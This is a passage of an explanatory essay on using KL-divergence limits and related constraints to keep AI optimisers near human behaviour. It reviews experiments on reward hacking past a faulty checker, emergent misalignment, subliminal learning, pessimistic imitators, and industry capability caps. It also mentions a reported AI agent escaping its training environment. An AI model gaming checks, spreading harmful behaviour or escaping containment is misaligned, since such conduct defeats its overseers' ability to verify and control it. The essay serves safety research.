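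A KL penalty limits how much the policy changes, but it doesn't ensure that the change is for the better. In an idealised version of training, if a policy starts at its anchor, its KL divergence from the anchor never exceeds (1 − p)/β, where p is the share of answers the checker accepts at the start and β is the strength of the penalty. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the probability of a hack changes by at most the square root of half the divergence.

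These guarantees are weak at practical values of β. Suppose the checker accepts 69.5 per cent of answers at the start. With β at 1, hacks can become at most 39 percentage points more common, but with β at 0.1 the formula gives no limit. Guaranteeing a change of no more than 5 points would require a β of about 61, and even ideal training would then raise the acceptance rate only from 69.5 to 69.8 per cent.

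Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The checker looked only at the last two digits of the 12-digit answer. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and wrong digits before it, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the check. The starting model produced a mixture of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, gives the smallest divergence from the starting model that could produce each result.

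| Model | Accepted | Correct | Hacks | Minimum KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% | 0 |
| After ordinary training | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0.80 |
| After training with audits | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 1.04 |

The policy that gets nearly everything right is further from the starting model than the one that gets nearly everything wrong, so a budget of 0.9 nats would have ruled out the first and permitted the second. The size of a change can therefore be a poor guide to its safety. These runs used no KL penalty, however, so they do not show what a penalised model would have learned.

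Ordinary training also did much worse than the ideal filter, which would have kept correct answers and hacks in their original proportions and been right 44 per cent of the time. Moya and colleagues trace the growth of hacks to two causes. Hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a large share tends to grow. Changes to the network that favour correct answers over rejected ones may also favour hacks even more, though this second effect can instead reduce hacking. In a simpler simulation, correctness rose throughout training when hacks began as a tenth of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as three tenths, and fell throughout when they began as half.

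Monitoring cannot fix this if it uses only the checker's verdicts. There could be two worlds where the correct answers in each are the hacks in the other. The checker accepts the same answers in both, so the training records are identical, and any change that reduces hacks in one world reduces correct answers in the other. A KL penalty depends only on the policy and its anchor, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two worlds either.

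Audits supply the missing information. In the run with audits, a trusted check showed whether each accepted answer was correct, and training pushed the model away from hacks in a direction chosen to leave the acceptance rate unchanged. When only a quarter of the accepted answers were audited, about 72 per run, the model still got 95.2 per cent right. The task was easy to audit because a program could compute the right answer, and auditing work that no human fully understands would be much harder.

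### Harm that spreads from narrow training

Damage from a bad training signal can also spread beyond the task. In 2025, Betley and others found that a language model trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question about lifestyle. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Reward hacking can also lead to it, so it is relevant to models trained with faulty checkers.

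Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents harmful behaviour learned on one subject from spreading to others. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on four sets of subtly harmful answers and asked it open-ended questions on other subjects. The anchor was the original instruction-tuned model, which they presumed to be well behaved. The model learned by imitating written examples, and the penalty, with a strength of 0.1, applied to its predictions on those examples rather than to its own output.

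| Training data | Harmful answers elsewhere, no penalty | With penalty | Harmful answers in the trained area, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed more than 90 per cent of the spread of harm in every case. It also cut the share of incoherent answers to unrelated questions from 11–23 per cent to about 2 per cent or less. But the model also learned the trained behaviour less well. Kaczér and colleagues count that as a drawback, because a good defence would stop harm from spreading while still letting the model learn from its training data.

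The loss on harmless tasks varied widely. One task was algebra in which symbols sometimes had new meanings, so a plus sign might stand for another operation. Another was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. For the last task, the team used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Qwen model on school mathematics. The penalty strength was again 0.1.

| Task | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
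|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra, swapped symbols (three versions) | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The penalty kept the model from learning the swapped symbols at all, slightly improved its Faroese and removed about an eighth of its gain in mathematics. Faroese may have been easier to learn under the penalty because the answers were passages from the provided text, and the original model could already give those a reasonable probability. With swapped symbols, the original model likely gave a high probability to an answer that was now wrong.

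A rough calculation for such a task assumes that the original model gives the right next token a one-in-a-million chance. Training with a penalty of 0.1 would then do best by raising that chance to about 68 per cent, and an answer with five such tokens would be right about 15 per cent of the time. The model actually scored only 0 to 1 per cent, so the penalty may also have kept training from getting started. Each algebra score comes from a single run.

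Kaczér and colleagues chose a penalty strength of 0.1 after trying a range of values. Across that range, settings that left less misalignment on unrelated questions also left the model worse at the behaviour it was being trained on. The scores on harmless tasks are all for 0.1, so they do not show whether a weaker penalty would have let the model learn the swapped symbols while still preventing most of the spread of misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and others (2026), who found that after training with the penalty, a little further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread.

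A narrower defence can avoid some of the capability loss. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in ordinary examples equal to 5 per cent of the training data, chosen because misaligned models assigned them low probability. Emergent misalignment fell by 94 per cent on average, and the model learned the swapped symbols as well as it did without a defence.

Liu, Dong and colleagues had similar success with a related problem in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). A model under malicious instructions can write lists of numbers that look harmless but make another model misaligned when it trains on them. The average strength of this hidden signal is the KL divergence between the first model's output under the malicious instructions and its output under neutral ones. Liu and colleagues penalised movement only along the direction associated with the malicious behaviour, and only beyond a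 set range. Misaligned answers fell from 29.6 to 6.5 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

### Does any tested setting keep both skill and safety?

On ordinary tasks, the constraint can remove most emergent misalignment while preserving most of the capability gained in training. With a penalty of 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept all of its improvement in Faroese and lost over 90 per cent of its emergent misalignment. The smaller model kept seven eighths of its gain in mathematics, although the team did not report its misalignment under the penalty. The swapped-symbol result shows that the constraint does not preserve capability this well when a task requires behaviour to which the anchor assigns very low probability.

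Superhuman work also requires unlikely behaviour, but perhaps less often. Swapping the symbols changes the right answer to almost every algebra problem, whereas a new proof might depend on a handful of unusual steps among thousands of ordinary ones. The constraint could therefore reduce skill at superhuman work by less than the algebra scores suggest, but none of these experiments measured that reduction.

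The safety result is harder to extend to a powerful optimiser. Emergent misalignment is a side effect, because nothing in the training data rewards a legal adviser for giving harmful answers about other subjects. A mild penalty can therefore remove it without opposing the training objective. When the unwanted behaviour itself earned the reward, as silence did for the Mixtral teacher, the optimiser used its KL budget for that behaviour, and even a budget of 10 nats did not prevent it. No experiment described here found a KL setting that allowed superhuman skill while blocking a harmful strategy that the reward favoured.

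## Is the trade-off inherent?

Part of the trade-off is inherent, and part comes from the developer's choices. With a fixed anchor and KL divergence as the measure, making a one-in-a-million result certain takes at least 13.8 nats under any training method, whether the result is a cure or a catastrophe. Every other measure of distance that depends only on the two policies' probabilities also treats equally rare actions alike, so switching to one would not remove this limit.

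The developer still chooses the reference policy, how to measure distance from it, and whether the limit applies to actions or to their results. Some of these choices reduce capability without improving safety, so that part of the loss is avoidable.

### An imitator that asks for help

The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues recommend as an anchor comes from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator starts with a large collection of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a starting weight, and raises the weight of the models that predict the demonstrator's actions well. It then ranks the models and shortlists each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it.

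An ordinary imitator would average the models' predictions. This one gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a)=\min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{shortlist}}\nu(a)$$

When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the human to choose the action.

The trusted human's coin for a harmful action always lands tails. If the shortlist holds two models, one that always predicts tails and one that predicts heads once in 200 tosses, the lowest probability for heads is zero and the lowest for tails is 0.995. The imitator therefore never chooses heads itself and asks for help once in 200 tosses. An optimiser with any finite KL budget can't choose heads either.

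This restores the guarantee that an ordinary imitator lacks. If the true model of the demonstrator is on the shortlist, the minimum for an action can't exceed the human's own probability of taking it. Lowering the anchor's probabilities can only raise the divergence, so for any policy π

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{human})$$

A 20-nat limit measured from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the human. Programs that copy humans until some new event and then pursue the optimiser's goal can make an ordinary imitator fail, but they can't raise any action's probability under the pessimistic imitator. When the new event comes, any such programs on the shortlist predict different actions from the true model, and the system asks a person what to do.

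### How often it asks, and why nobody can build it

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking has a finite expected value. The system must therefore ask less and less often, though the total number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the system would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and 20,000 in its first hundred million.

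They also ran a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and each client wants a "yes" to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 531,441 candidate models of the agent. A client quits if they have strong evidence that the recommendations don't match these preferences.

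In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times on average, and no client ever quit. Clients needed a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, so the agent made about 4 per cent of the recommendations. The theorem guarantees far less than this. With equal starting weights and the simulation's α of 10⁻¹⁴, its limit on the sum of the cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to constrain a run of any realistic length.

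The simulation was possible because its list of models was short and certain to include the right one. For a real person, the ideal list would contain every program that could describe human behaviour, and nobody knows a practical way to approximate it. The true model's starting weight must also be well above α, or the model may drop off the shortlist. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can't offer general guidance on estimating that weight, and admit that a computer model of a person will never match the person perfectly.

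A developer could train several networks on human data and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible. Networks trained on the same text probably make some of the same errors. If ten models of chemists each assign a probability of one in a thousand to proposing a certain nerve agent, the minimum is still one in a thousand, even if real chemists would never propose it.

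### What pessimism does to skill

A pessimistic anchor tightens the capability limit because it allows only some of the policies that a perfect model of the human would allow within the same budget. Suppose the true chance of a human playing a brilliant Go move is 1 in 10,000, but one model on the shortlist assigns it 1 in 100 million. Making the move certain then takes 18.4 nats instead of 9.2. If one model assigns the move zero probability, the optimiser can't play it until more evidence removes that model from the shortlist.

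Even ordinary behaviour uses up the KL budget. If the anchor's action probabilities add up to 0.9, a policy that always acts without asking diverges by at least 0.105 nats at that step, and 190 such steps use up 20 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimiser decline to act. A human then chooses the action, so the system performs at human level in the unfamiliar situations where its models disagree most. An ordinary imitator assigns some probability to unlikely actions. This makes it dangerous, but it also supplies some of the rare solutions that an optimiser can turn into superhuman skill.

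*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic reinforcement learner that asks a human mentor for help. Cohen and Hutter proved that it eventually does at least about as well as its mentor. They expect it to do modestly better than a human mentor, arguing informally that an agent with 99 per cent pessimism should still exploit any pattern it is more than 99 per cent sure of. The only stronger formal result for such general settings is that an agent eventually becomes optimal, and they had shown that an agent with this property can't be safe.

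### An anchor that is too sure of itself

Some of the skill loss caused by a KL penalty has nothing to do with human limits. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots that start from expert demonstrations and then improve by trial and error under a KL penalty, on tasks including walking and opening a door with a robotic hand. The usual anchor for such tasks is a neural network that predicts the mean and variance of a bell curve over possible movements in each situation.

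Rudner and colleagues found that the network's predicted variance collapsed almost to zero away from the expert demonstrations, where it should have been high because no expert had shown what to do. The anchor's probability was therefore concentrated around one precise movement, with no evidence for it. If the new policy's bell curve is as wide as the anchor's but its centre is 0.1 units away, the divergence is 0.5 nats when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 5,000 nats when it is 0.001. The penalty then overwhelms the reward and pulls the robot towards a movement that may be bad. Training became slow and unstable, and the robots performed worse than they could have.

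Setting a minimum variance would stop the divergence from exploding, but the anchor would still pull the robot towards poor movements in unfamiliar situations. A distribution with heavier tails helped only somewhat. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process worked. This statistical model predicts by comparing a new situation with the recorded ones, and its variance is small near the demonstrations and grows away from them. With this anchor, the same kind of KL-penalised training significantly outperformed the best earlier methods on a range of tasks.

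Developers of a KL-constrained system should therefore check their anchor before attributing a loss of skill to human-likeness. However, the robots had a reliable reward with nothing to exploit. In a new situation, the Gaussian process permits a wide range of movements, whereas the pessimistic imitator asks for help. The Gaussian process improves skill by loosening the constraint where there are no human demonstrations, which could be dangerous if the reward is flawed.

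### Other measures of distance

Measures of distance differ in how heavily they penalise rare actions. Total variation distance ignores rarity, so with a limit of 0.1 an optimiser could use any superhuman skill in a tenth of its attempts, but it could also cause an unprecedented catastrophe just as often.

Chi-squared divergence penalises rarity much more than KL does, because it averages the ratio of the two policies' probabilities instead of the logarithm of the ratio:

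$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right]-1$$

Making a one-in-a-million result certain gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 999,999. The table below compares four constraints, each just loose enough to allow a quantilizer that picks from the top 37 per cent of the anchor's actions. The worst case for a catastrophe equals the best case for a useful feat, so the last column gives both as one figure.

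| Constraint | Limit | Largest gain on a bell curve | Highest rate of a one-in-a-million result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.63 | No limit | 63% |
| KL | 1 nat | 1.41σ | 9.5% |
| Chi-squared | 1.72 | 1.16σ | 0.13% |
| Cap on every action | 2.7 times the anchor's probability | 1.02σ | 0.00027% |

Switching from KL to chi-squared keeps about four fifths of the gain on the bell curve and makes the worst-case catastrophe about 70 times rarer. That is a good trade for work that improves by degrees, such as writing clearer reports, but a bad one for a task that depends on a single rare success, because that success also becomes about 70 times rarer.

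### Limiting where the system ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a formal reason to use chi-squared and also apply it to something different. They measure how often the agent reaches each state of the world and what it does there, instead of comparing only its choices within each state. They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r under the anchor's behaviour. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the anchor, they prove that

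$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose a policy raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation with a chi-squared divergence of 1.44. If r is 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.53 standard deviations. If r is 0.5, the formula does not guarantee any improvement. Improving the proxy is therefore another way to reduce the loss of capability, because a better proxy allows a looser constraint.

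The weak point is r, which depends on a true reward that nobody can write down. A catastrophe that the anchor causes once in 10¹² attempts won't appear in any sample, but if its true reward were ten million standard deviations below average, it would reduce a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.09.

One of their simulations shows why the states matter. A controller gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost the same as the anchor at every step, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that nearly all penalties on the choices within each state fail to guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their proof applies to penalties averaged over steps. A limit on total KL divergence over a whole run restricts which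 states the agent reaches, but it leaves very little divergence for each step.

They tested the penalties in this simulation and three others. In one, self-driving cars regulate traffic and the proxy is average speed, which the cars can raise by blocking the on-ramps. In another, the agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic and the proxy leaves out political costs. In the last, a toy world, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn reward by standing where all the tomatoes look watered. Without a penalty, every agent ended up much worse than its anchor. In the table below, calculated from their median results, 0 per cent means doing as well as the anchor and 100 per cent as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

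| Simulation | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| Insulin | −3% | −8% | 81% | 86% |
| Tomatoes | 18% | 14% | 37% | 124% |

The insulin result is the best evidence that part of the capability loss is avoidable. A penalty on actions alone left the agent slightly worse than its anchor, while a penalty on states and actions let it achieve more than four fifths of the possible improvement. Most of that difference came from including states in the penalty, and using chi-squared divergence added little. (The 124 per cent figure presumably means that training on the true reward fell short of the optimum.) In the pandemic simulation, the agent missed almost nine tenths of the possible improvement even with the better penalty.

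These figures make every method look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a real developer couldn't measure true reward. Looking at states also has no advantage for a chatbot that writes a single reply, since the reply is the only action. In the chatbot test, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, against 16.37 for the anchor. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

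### Judging results instead of steps

A more radical proposal is to judge only the system's results and leave its steps unconstrained. In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' work, one commenter objected that their plan stops working once you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. The commenter argued that people would happily reward a system for winning a chess game or curing malaria, even if it took steps they would never have taken.

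Applying the KL limit to outcomes rather than steps could greatly reduce the divergence needed. Suppose chemists find a certain kind of cure in one project out of a hundred, but the only reliable route to it is a series of steps they would take once in 10¹² projects. Making the cure routine takes 27.6 nats if the limit applies to the steps and as little as 4.6 if it applies only to whether a cure results.

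Limiting results preserves more capability than limiting actions only if the description of the result leaves things out. If the description includes only a fall in cancer rates, it also covers MIRI's example of an AI that lowers them by spreading another fatal illness. If it includes everything that happened along the way, it restricts the system about as much as a limit on actions. The designer has to choose which consequences matter, and a wrong choice creates another faulty proxy. A limit based on the results humans usually get would also work against some of the most valuable results, such as eradicating malaria worldwide, because nobody has achieved them before.

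Another commenter replied that judging results may not extend to new situations any better than judging behaviour does. If people can tell from past rewards what to reward in a new situation, they can probably also tell from past behaviour what would be normal there. The original commenter agreed that there are limits to how far anyone should extrapolate, but thought AI systems could still find many unusual ways to achieve normal results.

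Which of them is right depends on the task. A win in chess is a win however strange the moves were, and a proof checker can verify a proof that no human would have thought of. For a system whose only output is a proof, a constraint towards human behaviour gives up skill for little benefit. A new economic policy is different, because people might misjudge its results for decades, until it was too late to undo the steps. The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues support neither side clearly. When they applied chi-squared to states but not actions, the pandemic result improved slightly, but the traffic result fell nearly to the anchor's level.

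### Is the limit a cost or the aim?

All these proposals treat the capability limit as a loss, but some developers now say they want one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published in November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

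The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of text. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. It has two parts:

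$$\text{loss}=H(\text{text})+\mathrm{KL}(\text{text}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

H(text) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. A model with a lower loss therefore diverges less from the text and better imitates whoever wrote it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures the loss on private code kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, models at 0.76 give a typical 1,000-token piece of that code about 10¹⁰⁰ times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it.

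A perplexity cap stops the base model from becoming too good at imitation, but the system could still do something no human would do. A KL constraint stops later training from taking the system too far from the base model, but the system could still be extremely capable if the base model were.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to The Rupture Brief, his figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that if a rule capped only the first stage of training, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which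 may be more dangerous. A KL limit measured from the base model would apply to the reinforcement learning stage.

But a KL limit is a poor way to set how far an AI exceeds people, because the same limit allows different gains in skill on different tasks. With a limit of 20 nats, an optimiser can raise its average score by 6.3σ if human scores follow a bell curve and by about 23σ if they follow an exponential distribution. Anyone who wants a particular ratio of machine to human ability would have to test the system's abilities directly.

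OpenAI's proposal gives no value for the first limit, and Constantin notes that it names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the yardstick a good candidate for one of the measures developers should track.

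### Is "decently superhuman" enough?

Whether people need more than the "decently-superhuman performance" that Cohen and colleagues hope for depends on whether the task is to meet a fixed standard or to beat a rival. A drug either works or it doesn't, and one that works is no less effective because a less constrained system would have found it a month earlier. With a KL budget of 20 nats per task, a system could routinely do anything that its anchor does more than once in 485 million attempts. That probably covers much of what people want done, including a lot of work that experts can already do, but only slowly or unreliably. It excludes results that need ideas further from human behaviour, and nobody knows how many of the most valuable discoveries need such ideas.

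The KL allowance also has to reset for each task, since 20 nats over the system's lifetime would be enough for only one or two such feats. But resetting it brings back the risk that the system builds a harmful plan out of many separate tasks.

In a contest, being better than humans may not be enough. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals every time and then lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero. Financial trading and network defence are contests too. If skill follows a bell curve, a defender with a budget of 20 nats can gain at most 6.3σ, while an attacker with the same anchor and 200 nats can gain 20σ. The defender will usually lose, even though both are superhuman.

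Developers face the same problem when they compete with each other. A developer that accepts a tight constraint while its rivals don't may lose customers and investment, and therefore influence over how the technology develops. OpenAI gives this as a reason for shared rules. It says that in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". The pressure is weaker where customers want a system that behaves predictably around people. In the game Diplomacy, agents trained to stay close to human play did far better among humans than an agent trained entirely by self-play, though the penalty that kept them close was too weak to provide much safety.

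A shared KL limit would remove some of the disadvantage, but developers could still compete by improving the base model, choosing an anchor whose rare outputs are more brilliant, or resetting the reference during training. Kaplan worries about the reverse, that a perplexity limit on the base model would push effort into reinforcement learning. Limiting both stages would leave fewer ways around the rule.

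Rivals would also have to trust each other's figures. Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so the scales aren't comparable. KL figures would have the same problem because each company would measure from its own anchor. To check a KL figure, an outsider needs samples from the trained model and the probabilities that the model and the anchor assign to them, which companies rarely share. Kaplan's post raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and evaluators with that access could run the check.
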